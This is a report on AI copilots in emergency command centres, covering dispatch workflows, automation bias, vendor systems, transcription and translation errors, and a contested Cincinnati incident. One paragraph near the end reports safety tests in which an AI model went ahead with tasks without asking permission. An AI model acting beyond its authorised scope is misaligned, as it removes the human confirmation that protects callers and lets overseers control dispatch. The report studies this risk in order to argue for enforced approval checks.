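# Automation bias and accountability when AI copilots work in emergency command centres

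## How an emergency command centre makes decisions

An emergency command centre is the room where staff take emergency calls, send police, fire and ambulance units, or coordinate the response to a large incident. The United States has about 6,000 dispatch centres, according to Type Investigations' *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* (2026), from rural rooms with a handful of staff to city operations that take millions of calls a year. Some centres are adding artificial intelligence that transcribes calls, ranks patients, suggests where a patrol car should wait or forecasts where a flood will spread. A copilot is a system of this kind that runs throughout a shift and offers alerts, summaries or recommendations unprompted. It advises officers, meaning everyone on duty who makes or passes on operational decisions, namely call-takers, dispatchers, supervisors and commanders.

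Putting a copilot in an emergency command centre raises the questions of whether its advice improves officers' decisions and who is accountable for the result when it does not. The answers depend on details of the work that are easy to miss from outside, such as who makes which decisions, what information they have on screen, and how fast they decide.

### One call, from first ring to arrival

Suppose a rider falls from a horse, the horse lands on him, and a bystander calls the emergency number. The first thing timed is how long the caller waits for a person to answer. In the United States, the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), a professional body, sets a benchmark of 90% of calls answered within 15 seconds, according to its *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*. *Learn more about NENA Standards*, a page from the local emergency-call district Morgan 911, adds that timing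 starts when the call reaches the centre and stops once two-way conversation can begin.

Nearly half of the 68 centres that gave Type Investigations their records missed the standard for answering calls in 2025. Los Angeles police answered 64% of 2.9 million calls in time, and more than 500,000 callers waited at least 40 seconds. Supervisors are mostly responsible for making sure callers get through. They see how many calls are waiting and which staff are at their desks, but not the individual emergencies. They make decisions about rosters, breaks and overtime, over hours rather than seconds. LAPD (2026) calculated that meeting the standard with an average of 332 emergency calls an hour requires 100 operators across a 24-hour day.

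The call-taker works from the caller's voice and a script. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes how the script works in the Welsh ambulance service's control centre at Cwmbran, which takes nearly 2,000 emergency medical calls a day. The call-taker picks one of 36 protocols, each an ordered set of questions for one type of incident. The answers produce a five- or six-character code in the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System. The system has many thousands of codes, and local policy assigns each of them to one of five main priority levels, from Red 1 down to Green 3. So when a red line appears on the dispatcher's screen, the software has already applied a judgement about urgency that the service made in advance for every caller whose answers produce that code.

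In the rider's case, if the bystander begins with "he's fallen off", the call-taker may well open the protocol for falls and then ask the scripted questions about the fall. Wilson and colleagues describe almost the same case. A person pinned under a heavy object or animal belongs under severe trauma, but the call can be filed as a fall from a small height because of the order in which the caller mentions things. The code then omits the crush injury, even though every step of the script worked as designed.

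Call-takers are often not clinicians, which partly explains why they follow a script. In Sweden they need no medical training and qualify after a 14-week course, according to *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*. They also have very little time. The American Heart Association's goal is for cardiac arrest to be recognised in under 60 seconds at a high-performing centre, and in under 90 seconds as a minimum standard. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* found a median time to recognition of 113 seconds. The median time to sending an ambulance was 88 seconds, so in many of these calls an ambulance was presumably sent before anyone in the room had recognised the cardiac arrest.

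The dispatcher chooses the ambulance. In a small centre, the call-taker and dispatcher may be the same person. In Sweden the jobs are separate, and *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* describes a call-taker who assesses and prioritises and a dispatcher who coordinates the ambulance fleet. The dispatcher works largely from computer-aided dispatch, the software that records incidents, shows which units are free and logs who went where. The rider's incident appears there as a line of text with a time, a place, an approximate age, a code, a colour and perhaps a few abbreviated words from the call-taker.

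The time between receiving a call and sending a unit depends on the place and on what the clock measures. At the fire department in Essen, Germany, *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents* found a mean of 1 minute 44 seconds from receiving a road-accident call to alerting a unit, with a standard deviation almost as large. The mean rose to 2 minutes 41 seconds when the alert came through a private service centre that relays automatic crash calls from cars. Kazakhstan's national rules allow five minutes for a stage that includes checking the address and giving instructions by telephone, according to *Urban Environmental Determinants and Spatiotemporal Patterns of Emergency Medical Service Response*. CONFIRE, a dispatch authority in California, splits the interval into four parts: another centre's pickup and transfer, its own pickup, the time until the call enters the queue,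 and the time from queue to first unit assigned. A claim that a product "saves 30 seconds" could refer to any one of these parts.

It is also unclear how much each second matters in general. NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, reported an average processing time of 1 minute 18 seconds in centres that followed the association's standard for emergency communications, against nearly 7 minutes in centres that followed no standard. However, better-run centres may simply be more likely to adopt one. According to the same article, no scientific evidence shows that the standard's specific targets are vital for adequate performance. Speed clearly matters for a cardiac arrest or a crushed chest, but for many other emergencies, sending the right unit may matter more than sending one quickly.

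In Wales a second pair of officers, a clinician and an allocator, looks over the same list to decide which patients need a critical care team, a unit that brings intensive care to the roadside by helicopter or car. They cover the whole country, while other ambulance dispatchers cover one area each. Their list therefore holds 100 calls on a quiet shift and as many as 250 on a busy one, with fewer than 50 visible at a time. They decide first whether to open a call, then whether to seek information directly from the scene, and finally whether to send a team. To help them make the second decision, they can listen to the call live and type questions for the call-taker to ask. They send a team to fewer than 1% of calls. Wilson and colleagues found that the officers interacted with each other or with someone outside the desk every two minutes on average, so they repeatedly have to leave the list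 and find their place again.

The service had already tried to help the two officers by giving call-takers a button to flag calls that might need critical care. The flags missed many such cases, and many were false alarms. The officers had another list to check and saw no benefit from it, and the service removed the function.

The responders sent to the scene make the last decisions. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*. They describe crews that receive preliminary details by radio and on a terminal in the vehicle, and use them to picture the scene on the way. On arrival the crew, or the field commander at a larger incident, judges the hazards and the patient's condition and decides what further help to call for. They are the first decision-makers to see the scene for themselves. *National profile of pediatric emergency medical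 service utilisation in Saudi Arabia* reports timings for this stage, though only for children: a median of about 12 minutes from dispatch to the scene, then nearly 3 more to reach the patient. If a serious injury was first labelled a "minor fall", the crew may have spent the drive preparing for the wrong injury.

Police dispatch follows the same sequence. Ramos, a Californian police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that its core has barely changed since the 1980s: a person answers, types, sets a priority and sends an officer. That is true of the order of jobs, but even before anyone proposed a copilot, software had taken over more of each job than this description suggests. In the Welsh centre, software already fixes the order of the questions, the label on the incident and the colour of the line.

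### Rationing ambulances in Sweden

All of this assumes that an ambulance is available. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish ambulance dispatchers, each with at least a year in the job, about shifts when none were available. Swedish dispatchers sort patients by a shared set of priorities. Level 1A is for an immediate threat to life and 1B for any other actual or possible threat to life; both call for an immediate response. Level 2A is urgent but normally goes without lights and sirens, 2B is urgent but gives dispatchers more room to consider the state of the fleet, and level 3 can wait. Some regions add a level 4 for less urgent transport.

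Patients below priority 1 who are still waiting for an ambulance go into an electronic queue that dispatchers call the *väntrum*, the waiting room. Someone has to keep checking, often with a nurse's help, whether these patients have got worse, and raise their priority if they have. One dispatcher described priority 2A as a priority 1 without the blue lights, and said that having several of them waiting at once was almost more stressful.

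A dispatcher may have to choose between an ambulance that is free but 30 minutes away and one that is 10 minutes away but still busy. Waiting for the nearer one is faster only if it comes free within 20 minutes, which the dispatcher has to guess from how long such jobs usually take. Sending the distant one also takes cover away from the area it leaves, where the next cardiac arrest may happen. Dispatchers therefore let lower-priority calls wait past their target times to keep an ambulance in reserve. Some also use planned transports to move an ambulance towards a thinly covered area, knowing they can interrupt the trip for a more urgent call.

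The dispatchers told Hill and colleagues that they liked automatic functions that speed up dispatch, but wanted some calls excluded, such as psychiatric cases, suicide and assault, where an officer may need to listen before sending help. They also described the strain of knowing that a patient could die in the queue when, as one put it, "I have nothing to send."

The interviews covered only thirteen volunteers from one national provider, so they cannot show how common these practices are. They also record how dispatchers explain their choices, not whether those choices helped patients. Still, they point to a risk with any copilot that picks the fastest ambulance for the patient at the top of the list. Dispatchers have to consider the whole region, and a recommendation can be right for that patient but bad for the region.

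### When the incident is a disaster

A dispatch room handles individual incidents, even when hundreds are open at once. A flood or wildfire creates problems that a dispatcher cannot solve by sending a unit, so a government opens an emergency operations centre. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Emergency Operations Center How-to Quick Reference Guide* (2022) describes a physical or virtual place where leaders coordinate information and resources to support the people on scene. Its staff gather and analyse reports, find and track equipment and crews, and plan for what the incident will need next. FEMA's training page *Command and Coordination* separates this support from tactics, which belong to the commander on scene, and from policy, which belongs to a group of senior officials. In practice this division varies, and some jurisdictions direct tactics from the centre while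 others use it only to supply resources.

The centre also works with organisations that dispatchers rarely deal with, such as transit agencies, port authorities and the owners of critical infrastructure, and through them it influences road closures and power cuts. Private companies own and operate most US critical infrastructure, according to FEMA, so a centre that wants the electricity off in a flooded district will generally have to ask the power company. Road closures likewise go through whichever authority controls the road. The officer who makes the request usually works from maps and summaries that analysts have prepared. A map may include a predictive overlay, a layer that shows what a model predicts, such as the likely extent of the water, rather than what someone has reported. The officer usually has more time than a dispatcher, often hours, but one decision can affect thousands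 of people, including those who need the road to get out or electricity to run a ventilator.

### Terms for error and responsibility

The terms for what can go wrong are easiest to define using the rider's case. Suppose the dispatch room now has a copilot that monitors his call and ranks it against the others.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a dispatcher who would question a colleague for labelling a call "minor fall" when the notes mention a horse accepts the same label from the copilot. Time pressure seems to make this worse. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people who had less time to look at a case beforehand relied more on the AI's suggestion. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the copilot raises no alert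 and the rider's call sits unopened far down the list. A *commission error* means acting on wrong advice despite contradictory evidence, as when the dispatcher follows a recommendation to send one ambulance without sirens while the caller shouts that the man cannot breathe.

*Under-reliance* is the opposite failing, in which an officer ignores correct advice that would have improved the decision. For example, the copilot correctly flags a crush injury, but the dispatcher, after a night of false alarms, does not raise the call's priority. An *override* is any decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Overrides that save patients cannot be distinguished from under-reliance using a log that records only who went where.

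*Human oversight* is the set of arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. A supervisor has it if she can see why the copilot ranked the rider so low, move him up, and turn the ranking off for the rest of the shift. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The dispatcher meets it when she explains to reviewers why the ambulance went elsewhere and accepts their findings. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or face punishment for it. A court might order the ambulance service, or the company that sold the copilot, to pay the rider's family. Even without a copilot, the family could seek answers from several people, including the call-taker who opened the falls protocol and whoever decided, long before the call, that a fall from a small height could wait.

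## How AI moves from answering questions to a standing copilot role

AI can gain considerable influence over dispatch before anyone authorises it to send an ambulance. This can happen in five steps, each of which may look like a small convenience when a centre adopts it. The earlier example of the fallen rider, whose call sits far down a dispatcher's list as a minor fall, illustrates these steps.

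1. The system answers a query. The dispatcher asks whether any of tonight's falls involve animals, and it finds the rider's call.
2. It volunteers information. The words "horse" and "can't breathe" appear at the top of her screen without her asking.
3. It recommends one option. A message advises her to send the critical care team.
4. It prepares the action. The order to the team is ready on her screen, and one click sends it.
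5. It acts unless stopped. The order goes out after ten seconds unless she cancels it.

A system that just answers queries is useful to a dispatcher only if she already suspects something and asks about it. If the system instead acts unless stopped, she has ten seconds to find a reason to stop it.

The steps describe who takes the initiative, but not which part of the job the software takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. This suits command centres better than an older model that placed all automation on a single ten-level scale. A transcription tool, for example, has no obvious place on that scale because it takes over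 much of the gathering and none of the choosing.

They started from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and wanted designers to look first at its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. A call-taker whose software highlights keywords still listens to the caller, but she must also watch the software's account of the call and decide what to do when it differs from what she hears.

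It is hard to tell how many centres have reached each step. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only considering a tool, so the share with a working copilot must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription and translation.

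### Singapore's HTX, from chatbot to dispatch demonstration

The Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) is the Singapore government's public-safety technology agency. It builds tools for the Home Team, which comprises the country's police, civil defence, prison, border and related services. Most accounts of these tools come from HTX itself, so its claims about their quality call for the same caution as any supplier's.

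In May 2025 HTX showed visitors Phoenix, a language model trained on Singaporean and Home Team material, and planned to offer it to officers as a chatbot for looking things up. *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium* (Giam, 2026), an article on HTX's website, reports that a larger version has been running since April 2026 in Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot platform. This version handles images, charts and video frames as well as text. By June it had processed "millions of tokens", the word fragments that such models read and write, but that total does not show how many officers use it or for which decisions.

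HTX runs Phoenix without internet access and without retrieval, the technique of looking up documents while composing an answer. Giam says this improves reliability as well as security. The security gain is clear, but the reliability gain is more doubtful because a model that relies on its training has no information about which roads flooded an hour ago unless someone enters it. An officer who doubts an answer also has no retrieved document to check it against. Yeo Shun Yi, the technical product manager for Phoenix, says that officers should treat its output as "draft assistance" and that errors can still occur.

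Even a tool that only answers questions can affect a decision. HTX's Fire Safety AI Assistant, also shown in 2025, uses inspection records and risk scores to answer officers' questions as they plan fire inspections. If it leaves out a building with a bad record, that building may not be inspected, even though an officer made the plan.

The Report Lodging Co-Pilot (R-COP) volunteers information, though to members of the public. *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact* (Giam, 2026) describes it as a chatbot that adapts its questions to the case while someone files a police report, and points out missing details. R-COP was one of ten AI applications that HTX had rolled out by June 2026, with another 30 due later that year, from more than 300 possible uses. HTX has a governance playbook to guide these deployments, and more than 600 officers had completed its AI training by late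 2025 (Giam, 2025, *HTX's Chief AI Officer shares insights at Milipol Paris 2025*).

HTX's chief AI officer and journalists have described current uses of AI, but dispatch is not among them. The Straits Times' *Home Team uses NVIDIA's latest AI chips to supercharge public safety robots* (2026) mentions facial recognition at border checkpoints, help with police reports and the removal of scam websites.

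Dispatch did feature in a demonstration at the 2025 showcase. Alfred See, an HTX engineer, presented a system that interprets video and sound from an emergency and then passes tasks to other AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. HTX listed the possible tasks as "dispatching resources, relaying incident details or generating incident reports", and showed how the system would work at a fire. As described, the system would cover all four functions, from gathering information to acting. HTX did not specify whether an officer would have to approve a dispatch first.

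See built it because there are too many incidents for officers to monitor them all. That is a good reason to let software watch the video, but a weaker reason to let the same software send the fire engine, because no officer has seen the video of the unmonitored incidents and could notice that the software has mistaken steam for smoke.

HTX has since announced plans that go in the same direction. Its agreement with the French AI company Mistral AI covers work on turning raw video into "actionable intelligence", according to Digital Watch's *Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency and Mistral AI partner*. A robotics centre that opened in September 2026 will develop agents that can act on behalf of humans, according to The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*. These agents are mainly meant to control robots, and neither plan shows that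 AI sends police or ambulances in Singapore today.

### Prompts, flags and a one-click queue

Commercial products have reached the intermediate steps. Motorola Solutions, a large supplier of police radios and control-room software, sells a set of AI functions called Assist. The company's *Finding clarity in a crisis* (2026) describes a version for real-time operators, the staff who search camera feeds, number-plate records and drone video during an incident and pass on what they find. They can search for a vehicle by typing a description, such as a particular bumper sticker. They also receive a live transcript of the emergency call with keywords highlighted. A third function, Response Assist, transcribes radio traffic and, without being asked, suggests next steps such as opening a certain camera feed or launching a drone.

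A centre that buys Assist for its search box can therefore end up with a system that makes recommendations. Motorola Solutions justifies the product by claiming that operators switch between seven or more platforms an average of ten times in a single incident, but it cites no source. Police in Glendale and the emergency communications chief of Lee County, Florida, speak well of Assist in the company's publicity or in press coverage. The Lee County chief praises its transcription and keywords. Neither describes following or rejecting a suggested next step, so the most influential function has the least evidence of use.

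Motorola puts an emblem on AI-supplied information so that operators can evaluate and verify it, according to Computer Weekly's *Motorola Solutions looks to boost public safety with expanded Assist AI*. Separate product labels describe the type of AI, who owns the data and what controls people have over it. The emblem is sensible, but it shows where information came from, not whether it is right, so a correct address and a misheard one would carry the same mark. When an operator reads the address out over the radio, the crew may not learn that it came from AI.

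Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, recently bought Prepared, which sells a similar platform to call centres. *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, a sponsored article on Police1, describes software that transcribes calls, highlights words such as "gunshot" or "unconscious", and gives call-takers and dispatchers the same summaries. The software also transcribes radio channels and alerts dispatchers to keywords, so that they do not miss a mayday.

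The article's most concrete example is a rescue on Lake Erie, where a boat carrying four people capsized seven miles offshore. The centre's older location technology placed the caller on land. Prepared supplied GPS coordinates on the lake and tracked the boat as it drifted two miles, and staff could reread every radio transmission. The coordinates probably mattered most, and Prepared didn't have to recommend anything to provide them.

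In centres that also use Axon's Fusus software, the flags can help trigger camera activations, requests for video and drone launches. Police1 does not explain whether a person confirms each action. If no one does, a flag for the word "gunshot" could send a drone over someone's house without human approval, rather than just alerting an officer.

Knogin, a smaller vendor, offers one-click approval in its copilot. Its May 2026 documentation, *Operator AI Copilot & Workspace*, describes a copilot that retrieves records linked to the incident the operator has open, ranks the nearest available units and suggests routes. Proposals to dispatch a unit, issue an alert or update a case wait in a queue until the operator confirms or rejects them. Each proposal includes references to its source records, and the software logs who accepted or rejected it and when. Knogin names no customer, so the documentation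 describes only a design, and nobody has shown how it performs on a busy night.

An investigator could use the log to see that a supervisor accepted a proposal at 02:14, but not whether she opened the source records first. At shift handover, a single acknowledgement gives the incoming operator the previous operator's whole workspace, including proposals still waiting for an answer. Some of those proposals may be based on a situation that has since changed, and the operator now responsible for them did not see it develop.

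The table places each product on the four functions. The placements are based on suppliers' descriptions, except where the Straits Times or Computer Weekly adds detail.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix in Teammate | Officer supplies the material | On request | Drafts for an officer to judge | None described | In use |
| Fire Safety AI Assistant | Searches inspection records | Interprets them on request | Helps officers select premises | None described | Shown in 2025 |
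| R-COP | Questions the person reporting | Flags missing details | None described | Helps draft the report | In use |
| HTX video system | Video and sound | Interprets the scene | Selects a response | Could dispatch units | Demonstrated in 2025 |
| Motorola Assist | Transcribes calls and radio | Highlights keywords | Suggests next steps | Left to the operator | Transcription in use; use of suggestions unclear |
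| Prepared by Axon | Transcribes calls and radio | Flags and summarises | Little described | Can help trigger cameras and drones | In use; no example of a triggered action |
| Knogin copilot | Retrieves linked records | Connects related incidents | Ranks units and routes | Acts after one click | Vendor documentation only |

### What changes when the system is always on

A query tool can mislead an officer only about the question she asked, while a copilot that runs all shift also influences which questions she thinks to ask. In the Welsh control room, the two officers who assign critical care teams already have more calls on their list than fit on the screen. If a copilot highlighted six, they would presumably open those six first. That would help if the rider's call were one of them, but otherwise the copilot would make it harder to find, because the officers would spend their time on other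 calls.

Dispatchers may also read meaning into a copilot's lack of alerts. If a copilot that normally raises alerts has raised none about a horse rider, a dispatcher may take that as a sign that he is all right, even though the software may have transcribed the word "horse" incorrectly. She would not draw that conclusion from the blank screen of a search tool she hadn't used.

A standing recommendation also becomes the default. Suppose the copilot recommends a free but distant ambulance, and the dispatcher thinks a busy one nearby will soon be free. Accepting the suggestion takes one click. Rejecting it means finding the other crew, estimating when they will be free and perhaps explaining later why she did so. Even if she considers both options carefully, rejecting the suggestion takes more effort. The same applies to less urgent decisions, such as where patrols wait between calls. Dubai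 Police have demonstrated a map that suggests these positions, according to Khaleej Times' *AI maps guide Dubai Police patrols to emergencies, help redistribute coverage* (2026).

A shared AI summary can also make officers less able to catch one another's mistakes, which they do partly because they come to an incident with different information. In an invented example, a call-taker, a dispatcher and a supervisor would each overlook the rider's crush injury one time in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook it about once in a thousand calls (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all relied on one AI summary that left out the horse one time in ten, they could all overlook the injury nearly one time in ten. Real officers are never fully independent, since they already share the call-taker's notes and the priority code, but three people who agree because they read the same summary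 still provide little more assurance than one.

Older research on human dispatchers suggests that an error made at dispatch can affect what officers later report. In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, Cottrell and Hsiung recall research by the criminologist Hal Pepinsky on whether patrol officers reported offences. If the dispatcher had named no offence, or had sent officers to check an attempted or victimless one, the chance that they would report an offence was practically zero. Although the officers could look for themselves at the scene, the dispatcher's description seems to have determined whether they reported an offence. Cottrell and Hsiung worry that poorly trained call-takers will now feed bad data into systems on which a whole agency relies. An incorrect transcript could have the same effect even if the call-taker is excellent.

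Sharing also has advantages. In one large department that used Prepared, call-takers and dispatchers sat on separate floors, and dispatchers had to telephone whenever information was missing. Now both groups can read the same summary, which is surely faster, and a correction can reach everyone at once. However, the telephone call also gave the dispatcher a chance to ask exactly what the caller had said. In the sponsored article, Monica Million, a former president of NENA, praises Prepared for providing a second ear on a critical call without taking up another person. That is an improvement for a centre with nobody to spare, but a centre where a colleague used to listen in would lose an independent listener.

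### Permission to act

Software that can rank ambulances and fill in a dispatch order could send an ambulance itself if an officer did not have to confirm the order. A centre could remove that requirement by changing a setting, without making the model any more accurate, and errors would then take effect before anyone had reviewed them. While a wrong suggestion takes up some of the dispatcher's attention, a wrong dispatch takes an ambulance away from its area, and recalling it does not recover the lost minutes.

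It therefore makes more sense to decide separately for each action whether the software may take it by itself than to decide once for the whole product. Opening a camera feed is easy to reverse, though it may intrude on someone's privacy. Launching a drone uses up a scarce resource, and an evacuation alert sends people onto the roads, where a correction may not reach them. A centre could let the software open the feed by itself, require confirmation for the drone and require a second officer for the alert. Some centres already let AI deal directly with callers on non-emergency lines, and *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, plan to do the same.

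Requiring approval also works only if the software waits for it. OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to a September 2026 Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Engineers say a system exceeds its authorised scope when it does something it is able to do but not allowed to do. Those tests did not involve emergency dispatch, but a dispatch agent would need the same kind of access to outside tools, and a written instruction to ask first would be a weak safeguard.

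A firmer approach is to put the limit outside the model, in dispatch software that rejects any order an officer hasn't confirmed. Knogin's queue would do this if it works as described. The confirmation is a real check only if the officer can find out enough to judge the order before she clicks. If a centre later lets routine proposals skip the queue on busy nights, the system will act on them unless an officer intervenes, when officers have the least time to do so.

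## Transcripts, translations and incident labels that others act on

An officer who confirms a dispatch order usually judges it from text that may have changed form several times since the call. Speech becomes a transcript, which may need translating. A person or a program then summarises it, chooses an incident label and messages the crews. Most people who act on the result never hear the call. Errors are easiest to catch while the caller is still on the line and the call-taker can ask again.

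### From speech to text

In Norfolk, Virginia, call-takers and supervisors already read live transcripts of emergency calls in a product called RapidSOS Communicator, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). The call-taker can check the text against the caller's voice, but a supervisor at another desk can do so only by listening in.

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a test on audio from police body-worn cameras, where people talk over one another against background noise. In a sample of 484 words, the software got 84 wrong, left out 46 and added 27, an error rate of 32%. The sample is tiny, and current systems do far better on clean speech. In *Beyond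 Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, Google's Gemini got 2.1% of words wrong in English recorded in quiet conditions and 7.8% in other languages.

The measure counts every word equally, so changing "he can't breathe" to "he can breathe" is one error, the same as mishearing "um". Callers also often say no without using a word. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems misrecognised sounds such as "uh-uh" and "mm-hm" in over 90% of cases, typically by dropping or distorting them. If a call-taker asks whether the patient is awake and hears "uh-uh", a dispatcher reading the transcript may see the question without the answer.

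Addresses are difficult for speech recognisers because street names are often rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found that one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones in recordings of people reading aloud. For 54% of all the words it missed, at least one of two other recognisers transcribed the word correctly from the same recording. The sound was therefore often clear enough to identify the word, and a call-taker who knows the district would have a fair chance of catching the mistake. She can also check the address against location data from the caller's phone.

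For some accents the whole transcript is less reliable. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed system for Caribbean emergency calls, cites work that cut the error rate on Jamaican Patois from 89% to 30% by training a recogniser on Caribbean speech. The typical rate for standard English is under 5%. Stress may widen the gap, because frightened speakers tend to fall back on the broadest form of their dialect. When a caller whispers, the software may leave out words it can't make out, with no gap in the text to mark them. The call-taker can hear the whispering, which may be the most important fact about the call.

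Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, tested six systems on 99 artificial German dialogues. They added noise from crowds, traffic and ambulance interiors at five volumes, and noise from crowded indoor spaces degraded transcription the most. One of the worst performers was a system that its developers had adapted to rescue dialogues, using only about an hour and a half of speech. A supplier's statement that it trained a product on emergency speech is therefore weak evidence of how well the product works.

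Moser and colleagues also counted errors in medical terms separately, since changing "intravenously" to "intramuscularly" could endanger a patient. But they designed that count for formal medical records, and it leaves out everyday expressions a bystander is likely to use, such as "collapsed" and "no pulse". They acknowledge that a tool for live triage might need to include them. A system could therefore score well on medical terms and still perform poorly on an emergency call. The voices were also synthetic, so the results don't show how well the systems transcribe panicked callers.

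Radio traffic has its own vocabulary, and in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that off-the-shelf speech recognisers made systematic errors on operationally important terms in police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. They showed that a statistical correction can give more reliable keyword counts across a large collection of recordings. The correction is useful to researchers, but it can't restore a word missing from a single transmission. A product that alerts dispatchers to keywords on the radio will miss an officer's call for help if the transcript doesn't contain the keyword.

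### Texting 911 in 55 languages

A call-taker usually can't read the original of a translated message, so she loses her best check on it. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a machine translation service that an Ohio city of 900,000 people added to its text-to-911 line. Court and Elsner are university researchers, and Downing is a social worker whose team supports immigrant and refugee victims of crime. The service was advertised as covering 55 languages and letting residents text 911 "in their native language".

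None of the press coverage listed the languages, so the researchers had to ask the 911 centre for them. The list left out some of the languages most commonly spoken in the county. Messages in non-Latin scripts worked only for AT&T customers.

In September 2025 two of Downing's colleagues tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, with phrases based on real text messages. The system supported only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in texts, and dialect words and spellings caused problems. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that almost always texts in Latin letters, and the tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

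The software supplier used Microsoft's Azure service to detect and translate languages. The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data, and nobody was measuring whether the tool shortened response times, which was its stated purpose. No human translator checked the messages, live or afterwards. The dispatcher saw the original and the translation, but the person texting did not see the translation or the name of the detected language, and received no notice that a machine was translating.

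Suppose a woman texts that her husband has no gun, and the translation drops the "no". The dispatcher sees a clear English sentence and has no reason to doubt it. The woman might know enough English to spot the mistake, but she never sees the translation. Court and colleagues therefore recommend showing the translation and the detected language to both the texter and the dispatcher. They accept that long notices could slow or confuse people in an emergency, and that this needs testing.

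Court and colleagues also recommend that, before a centre buys a system, suppliers report its accuracy for each language pair in emergency-like conditions and explain known risks and unsuitable uses. Centres should study and plan for likely failures, and keep qualified interpreters as backup for the most heavily used languages. After launch, centres should keep testing on real messages with help from local communities, publish the scores, and let users report errors or switch to a human interpreter promptly. Court and colleagues also question whether 911 is the right place to pilot automatic translation.

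People who can speak safely can call and use a human interpreter, which the city provided for about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024. Its dispatchers encourage anyone who texts to call if possible. For these people, the service's translation should be compared with a human interpreter's rather than with having none. The argument that a rough translation is better than none is stronger for someone who is hiding from an attacker and can't speak. Translation quality matters most to people in that position, because they depend on the text line.

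The study involved two testers and one recently launched service, and the researchers didn't have access to enough real exchanges for a statistical analysis. The study identifies ways a message can go wrong but can't show how often that happens.

### What a summary leaves out

A full transcript takes too long to read during an emergency, so software shortens it. The closest error measurements come from medicine. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* used simulated clinic visits to test five products that write clinical notes. The four that supplied transcripts made an average of 13.9 transcription errors per case, and about a fifth of those errors reached the note.

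Shortening the text thus removed most of the transcription errors, perhaps because many involved unimportant words. But it also introduced new errors, and most of the errors in every product's notes were omissions. The fifth product supplied an edited summary instead of a transcript, and its notes had about twice the error rate of the next worst product. Without a transcript, a reader also has less to check the note against.

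Omissions are hard to notice because the remaining text can be true, as when a summary reports a rider's fall but does not mention the horse. The call-taker is most likely to notice the omission, but only if she reads the summary before taking her next call.

Snohomish County, Washington, is testing a copilot called Cora on real emergency calls. It can log notes and addresses and suggest questions for the call-taker to ask, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, the centre's director, Kurt Mills, says it gives "checkmarks and confirmation" that the call-taker has collected the information. The checkmarks could keep call-takers from forgetting a question, but could also lead them to stop asking too early if one appears beside an address that the software transcribed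 incorrectly.

### A shooting label in Cincinnati

An incident label reduces the call to a few words and a priority. Shenee McClendon's lawsuit over the death of her son, Amir Jordan, in Cincinnati, Ohio, alleges that a label stayed in force after the call-taker had entered information that contradicted it. The suit blames the centre's staff and managers and does not allege that AI was involved. This account comes from WVXU's *Lawsuit alleges chronic problems at 911 center*. WVXU had not independently verified the claims, the defendants had not answered them in court, and the city declined to comment.

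| Time, 29 August 2024 | What happened, according to the suit |
|---|---|
| 5:47 pm | A man calls 911. The call-taker writes "FEMALE SHOT AT COMP …" and classifies the call as a shooting, which makes it Priority 1-Red. The call then disconnects. |
| 5:50:03 | The call-taker adds that a "female shot at him" and that a vehicle's windshield is broken. |
| 5:50:13 | She or he adds "he was not shot" and "female fired shots". |
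| 5:51:04 | A dispatcher assigns six police units. |
| 5:51:40 | After reconnecting with the caller, the call-taker adds that the woman has left, and describes her and her vehicle. |
| 5:53:52 | The dispatcher sends a seventh unit. |
| 5:54:51 | The dispatcher sends an eighth unit. |
| About 5:56 | A police car responding in emergency mode hits and kills Jordan, 19, as he crosses the street. |

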